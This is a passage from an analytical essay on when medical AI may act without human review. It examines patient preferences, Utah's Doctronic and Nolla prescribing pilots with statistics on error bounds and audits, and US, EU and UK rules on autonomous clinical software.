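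In the Irish study, 67.2% of patients preferred a radiologist even when asked to suppose that AI was the more accurate reader, which suggests that people don't oppose autonomous AI only because they think it less accurate. This counts against Muyskens and colleagues' suggestion that patients may not care much about the human side of care when they weigh it against efficacy. But in an earlier study that Radiology Business describes, most patients said they would rather let the computer do the work if research showed it to be superior, although they didn't want an algorithm alone to read their scans.

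The British poll gives mixed support to Muyskens and colleagues' prediction that resistance will fade as people learn more. Among respondents very familiar with AI, 76% were comfortable with its use in healthcare, compared with 40% of all respondents. Familiarity may make people more comfortable, or people who like AI may learn more about it. After respondents had read arguments for and against its use, the overall figure was still 40%, but reading a few arguments in an online poll is a weak test of how years of good results might change opinion.

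The argument against AI that worried respondents most was that doctors might blindly follow an incorrect diagnosis. This worry is about doctors failing to catch errors as well as about AI making them.

### How far should public preference decide?

A patient's preference about their own care should count for more than their preference about everyone's care. If 67% of patients want a radiologist to read their scans, that is a good reason to offer them one where possible, but a much weaker reason to stop the other 33% from choosing a faster result or to leave scans unread in places without radiologists.

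Preferences also affect health by changing what people do. Suppose a screening programme replaces its radiologists with an AI and sensitivity rises from 80% to 84%. If attendance falls by more than about 5%, the programme will find fewer cancers. A survey can't show whether this would happen, because people often accept in practice what they reject in a questionnaire. In the American trial of autonomous eye screening for young people with diabetes, everyone in the AI group completed the examination, though they had all agreed to join the trial.

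Kaas and colleagues consider an AI system ethically acceptable if nobody affected by it could reasonably object to its use, regardless of what the majority prefers. An objection is reasonable if the person making it is seeking terms that others could accept too. A patient who wanted to ban autonomous reading everywhere would have to justify the ban to people whose scans would then go unread. It would ask much less of others if the patient only wanted to be told that an AI had read their scan, and to have a radiologist look at it if one was available. Clinicians can object too. For example, a surgeon could reasonably refuse to take the blame for readings that the hospital gave them no time to check.

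## How have regulators and pilot schemes removed the human in practice?

Regulators who let an AI act alone usually withdraw the human gradually, so that each stage gives some evidence about whether the next is safe. A full sequence would have five stages:

1. Tests on past cases. Developers run the AI on stored cases with known answers. This puts no patient at risk, but the cases may not resemble those the AI will meet later.
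2. Silent running. The AI works on new cases alongside clinicians, who don't see its answers.
3. Approval of every output. The AI makes a proposal and a clinician decides.
4. Later review. The AI's output takes effect at once, and a clinician checks every case afterwards.
5. Random audits. A clinician checks only a sample, and a rule fixed in advance restores human approval if something goes wrong.

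The AI becomes autonomous at stage 4. Silent running is worth doing before then, although it is tempting to skip because it benefits no one while it lasts. Researchers in the British breast-screening study learned from it that they had to reset their AI's threshold. It also measures agreement between doctor and AI better than stage 3 does, because a doctor who has already seen the AI's answer may go along with it.

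### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots follow most of this sequence, and the state publishes its agreements with the companies. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with a licensing authority not to enforce certain state rules against one company while it tests one product. The first medical agreement was with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI renews prescriptions.

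The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a program that renews prescriptions. A patient with no refills left for her blood pressure tablets, for example, proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The program compares the label with a national record of dispensed drugs, then asks her whether the tablets work and whether she has had side effects, allergies or recent illness or takes other medicines. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

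The original list had 192 drugs, including ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the pilot excludes pain management drugs, ADHD medications and injectables. The agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, but allows some drugs that can do serious harm, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

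Nolla Health's pilot, which opened in October 2026, goes further in one respect, because its AI can write a patient's first prescription. Patients scan their faces with an app, which scores their acne and chooses among eight creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The app can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or has severe acne.

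| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Doctors check a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

Utah has since changed the first threshold for Doctronic. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs its own 250 renewals before it can advance, and the Office must still approve the move. For Nolla, two doctors must approve each prescription in the first phase. Nolla can advance only if the doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI misses no "hard stop", meaning a reason the patient must not have the drug. Doctronic's original agreement lists the measures the state will track, such as agreement with doctors, but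 sets no required levels for them.

Neither pilot appears to include silent running. Doctronic went from a comparison on past cases to live renewals that a doctor approves.

### What 250 cases without an error can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a program that makes a serious error once in 500 renewals will often get through 250 without one. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

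(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the limit used earlier for catastrophes, and statisticians call it the rule of three. For 250 cases, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest rate that still fits | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
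|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first phase) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, first two phases) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases as first agreed) | 0.24% | 24 |

These limits are the worst rates that fit the data, and the most likely rates are better. The limits also depend on the reviewers noticing every error and on later patients resembling the early ones.

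The change to 250 renewals in each group matters because of the second assumption. Under the original wording, the first 250 patients might have included only 20 who took a blood thinner. Even with no errors in those 20 cases, the error rate could still have been as high as about 14% for the drugs where mistakes are most dangerous. If the state now uses the nine drug classes in the original list as its groups, doctors must first approve 2,250 renewals instead of 250.

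Nolla's rule about hard stops has a similar weakness, because only patients who have a hard stop can test it. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all 10, it might still miss as many as a quarter of such patients in the long run.

### Agreement is not the same as being right

Medical Economics (2026) reports that a comparison with doctors helped inform Utah's decision to approve Doctronic's pilot. The AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, which implies four disagreements. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disagreement is about 0.2% to 2.0%, or 20 to 200 in every 10,000 cases.

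The cases were urgent care visits, not renewals. In urgent care, a doctor decides how to treat a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. According to the company's proposal to the state, which forms part of the agreement, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of the cases. So in at least 91 of the 500 cases, the two disagreed about the diagnosis but had matching treatment plans. Either many different diagnoses led to the same treatment, or the study used a loose standard for what counted as a match. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

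Even if the AI and the doctor always agreed, both could be wrong. The study's expert reviewers thought the AI had done better than the doctor in 36.1% of the cases where their diagnoses differed.

Agreement can also be high because most cases are easy. If doctors would refuse only 20 of every 1,000 requests, a program that approved everyone would agree with them 98% of the time, enough to pass a 95% threshold. For Nolla, the separate rule about hard stops guards against this. The percentage is also uncertain. If the AI agrees with doctors on 95 of Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate of agreement could be anything from about 89% to 98%.

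### The first results

Doctronic has published results for its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. Here is what these percentages mean for 1,000 requests, assuming the figures for escalated cases apply to every request the AI didn't renew.

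| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| AI does not renew, doctor agrees | 193 |
| AI does not renew, doctor finds it too cautious | 87 |

If the AI had been acting alone, the 22 renewals in the third row would have gone to a pharmacy. The doctors may only have wanted a recent test result, so these renewals would not necessarily have injured anyone. In an earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the company had rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had told the Office of any serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to trick the program found possible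 weaknesses, though the Office thinks they are unlikely to harm ordinary users.

The lack of serious incidents is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor had to approve every renewal. The 97% approval rate is also biased upward. Second doctors looked only at cases where the first had doubts, so they could raise the rate but never lower it. A fairer method would also send them some of the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. The reviewers work for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

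According to slides Utah prepared for the medical licensing board, clinicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is the best evidence so far that the AI meets the error condition, since it suggests that the AI behaves like another doctor. The evidence would be stronger if the doctors had made their decisions before seeing the AI's.

The slides describe the AI's overcaution as good, and it probably is at this stage. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A retuned program would probably approve some of the 87 patients held back needlessly, but also some of the 193 rightly held back. The doctors would not have reviewed this version, so the state would need new reviews before relying on it.

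### Doctors' objections and the replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on poor treatment for months or years.

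The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the program was already operating safely because a doctor reviewed every decision. This is a good defence of the first phase, but not of the later ones, which remove the doctor's approval. The state has since set up a working group with the board. Nolla met the board before getting permission, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

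John Whyte of the AMA objected more broadly that AI prescribing without a doctor's input puts patients and doctors at serious risk. Becker's Hospital Review reports concerns that people with addictions might manipulate the program and that it might miss subtle signs or interactions a doctor would notice. The ban on controlled substances addresses much of the first concern. On the second, Oskowitz says the AI makes more checks than a doctor does in a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". More checks may well help, but no published result comes close to supporting "infinitely safer".

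The American College of Physicians (ACP) objects that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe for independent use, which is correct for the reasons above. It also points out that a refill request may be a chance to spot a worsening condition, a benefit of the human check that comparing decisions could miss.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives a better answer than the state's letter to the board by comparing the pilot with what patients get now. Covering doctors often work through a queue of renewals with little individual review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. If the ordinary check is brief or absent, an AI that asks eight sets of questions might be an improvement.

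The Office accepts that this comparison has limits. A record of dispensed drugs shows which tablets a patient collected, but not their kidney function, their blood pressure or a doctor's recent decision to stop the drug. The Office writes that such information matters most for long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still decided not to require access to full medical records, because many of the patients who would benefit most don't have a regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and document the reasons given by those who refuse.

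The memo also proposed extra safeguards for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for example, the AI should ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and patients should see a doctor after about 90 days. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a recent blood test on file. These precautions are sensible, but the blood test is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement in the same memo that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The state has removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

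### Do the pilots meet the three conditions?

Doctronic hasn't yet shown that it meets the error condition. The reviewers usually agree with it, but nobody has measured doctors' error rate on the same kind of renewal for comparison. Nolla has no published results.

Most of Doctronic's drugs seem to meet the harm condition. A mistaken 30-day renewal of an allergy tablet is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed before anyone catches the error. The harm condition would therefore support removing the doctor for some groups of drugs and keeping one for others, and the state's move to separate groups makes this possible.

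Nolla probably meets the harm condition. The most likely side effects of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, and patients can stop using the creams. Some of the same drugs are also available without a prescription, which reduces both the danger and the benefit of letting an AI prescribe them. The app costs about $5 a month and a dermatologist visit costs $150 to $300, so patients could save a useful amount of money. This probably isn't a large gain in wellbeing for most people with mild acne, but it may be for those who can't afford a dermatologist.

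The potential benefit of Doctronic is larger but less certain. The memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, the company's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths. But his figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals don't lower its price. Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* reports that Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh make a similar objection in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, pointing out that side effects, complicated regimens and poor health literacy also stop people taking their medicines.

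After three months, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It should measure the benefits of the online service separately from those of removing the doctor. Patients in the first phase could already use the service at any hour, with a doctor approving the result. Removing the doctor saves the wait for that approval and its cost. Doctors could also avoid many renewals without AI by writing prescriptions that last longer. Doctronic's own proposal cites an AMA article on how annual prescriptions can save doctors two hours a day.

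### When should the human come back?

An audit protects patients only if its results can change what happens next. Suppose Doctronic's AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month alone and gets 10 of them seriously wrong. A 10% audit would have about a 35% chance of sampling none of the 10, and a 5% audit about a 60% chance. Over three months at the same rate, the chance that a 10% audit finds nothing falls to about 4%, so it would probably reveal the problem, but only after up to 30 bad renewals.

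A hospital or state could decide beforehand how many errors in a sample should lead it to restore human approval. For example, it might tolerate an error rate of 1%, audit 100 renewals a month and bring the doctor back if it found four or more errors. If the true rate stayed at 1%, this rule would bring the doctor back needlessly in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the audit would have a 74% chance each month of finding enough errors to bring the doctor back. Lowering the threshold to three errors would make it easier to detect a rise in the error rate but cause more false alarms.

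Utah's rule for its treatment pilots, which include Nolla's, instead applies after specific events. A company must report a severe harm, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours. The autonomous service then stops immediately, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. This works for sudden and obvious harm, such as a bad reaction to a cream, but less well for slow harm that nobody connects with a prescription renewal, such as gradual kidney damage. A pilot that handles long-term drugs therefore also needs a trigger based on audits.

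Fierce Healthcare describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000. If doctors found no errors, reviewing all 1,000 would put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the true error rate, compared with 3% if they reviewed only 100.

### United States

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh raise two federal questions about Doctronic.

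The first question is whether the program is a medical device. If it is, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would typically need to review it before patients used it, even in a pilot, and doesn't appear to have done so. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, and a program that acts with no professional involved can't easily qualify. Removing the human can therefore make a program subject to device law when it would otherwise be exempt.

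Device review mostly reflects the error and harm conditions, because the FDA demands more evidence for riskier devices. But the agency doesn't always compare the AI with humans. For example, to get IDx-DR authorised, its maker had to beat fixed targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

The second question is whether an AI may prescribe at all. Federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a refill, which Gerke takes to mean a human. She thinks what is happening in Utah might break the law, but the FDA has chosen not to act.

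Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah replies that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription. But under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, even if the doctor has had no contact with the patient. That term makes it harder to argue that the doctor has authorised the refill in more than name. The term also conflicts with the Office's public assurance that the licensing standards for the doctors involved are "untouched".

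The relief covers only state enforcement and doesn't shield anyone from lawsuits, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic had stated in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The Office objected, and says that companies in its pilots may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

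The FDA told Politico in January that the issue was outside its purview, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. A pilot that depends on the FDA not intervening is fragile, since a new head of the agency could take a different view.

The proposed Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI count as a prescriber if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The federal review would protect patients by covering error rates and harm, but the bill doesn't require the benefits of automation to be large. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

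### European Union

The EU already allows one company to sell software that reports some X-rays without a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for its ChestLink software, which means that it meets EU requirements and can be sold across the EU. ChestLink writes the final report when it is highly confident that a chest X-ray is normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

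Oxipit's plan for introducing ChestLink resembles the five stages. The company first runs it on a hospital's past X-rays to see how many it could report. ChestLink then works under radiologists' supervision, and only afterwards reports alone.

EU device law classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision could do. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the second highest, which covers software whose errors could cause a serious decline in health. An independent body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before granting the CE mark. The class corresponds to the harm condition, and the evidence of performance corresponds to the error condition. The law also requires that benefits outweigh risks, but this is weaker than the benefit condition because a small benefit can outweigh a very small risk.

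Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI, which includes most medical AI that needs an outside assessment, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the AI's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the AI's risk, autonomy and setting, so the article mainly reflects the harm condition.

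Article 14 probably doesn't require a human to approve each output. Lawmakers explicitly included such a requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features: two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for medical AI. But it does require that a person can disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", which is difficult if nobody looks at an X-ray report until the patient has gone home. A program with random audits and a way to recall its reports might comply, but one that nobody monitored almost certainly wouldn't.

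As of December 2026, Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of medical devices, so hospitals have time to prepare. The Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for applying these duties to medical devices, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would postpone it to August 2028.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, but an organisation that uses health data in such a decision normally needs the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also protect the person's interests, for example by letting them ask for a human to intervene.

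A refusal to renew someone's heart medicine would probably count as significant. It is less clear whether a report that an X-ray is normal would count, although a missed cancer certainly affects the patient. The rule may still apply when a human is involved. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's highest court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By analogy, an AI's spine report might be an automated decision if surgeons nearly always followed it.

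This right is meant to give people some control over decisions about them. It is not based on any of the three conditions, and it applies even if the AI is more accurate than any doctor.

### United Kingdom

In Britain, the obstacle to autonomous X-ray reports is a set of radiation safety rules, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017. A hospital must make sure that a trained person, whom it has entitled to do the task, evaluates and records the result of each medical exposure to radiation. Software can't be that person, so a hospital that bought ChestLink would still need a human to take responsibility for each report. A screening programme that wanted an AI to clear mammograms alone would face the same problem.

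The rules don't follow the harm condition closely. They apply to imaging that exposes patients to radiation, so they cover X-rays, CT scans and mammograms but not MRI or photographs of the retina. A hospital would need a human to sign the report on an easy chest X-ray, but these particular rules wouldn't stop Spine AI from reporting on its own an MRI scan that showed dangerous pressure on the nerves.

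A signature doesn't guarantee that someone has checked the scan carefully. If Britain wants to allow some autonomous reporting, an exception with conditions would be more honest than accepting signatures from people who have barely looked at the scans.

Britain has its own version of the data-protection right. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the limits on automated decisions in general but keeps strict ones for decisions that use health data. It treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and a rushed signature might not count as such involvement.

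| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Closest condition |
|---|---|---|
| US device review | In force | Error and harm |
| US requirement for a licensed prescriber | In force | None (it concerns who may decide) |
| Healthy Technology Act | Proposed | Error and harm |
| EU device classes and CE mark | In force | Harm and error |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not yet applied to medical devices | Harm |
| EU and UK limits on automated decisions | In force | None (they protect people's control) |
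| UK radiation rules | In force | None (they concern who may report) |

None of these rules requires a large gain in speed, accuracy or cost before the human is removed. Payment decisions come closer to requiring such a gain. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, proposed a new payment category for software-based medical services, with 21 billing codes that include AI for diabetic eye disease. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that paying for each use may not suit autonomous AI, because most of the cost is incurred before the first patient is tested and each extra use costs very little. A company paid this way would earn more by testing more people, whether or not their health improved.
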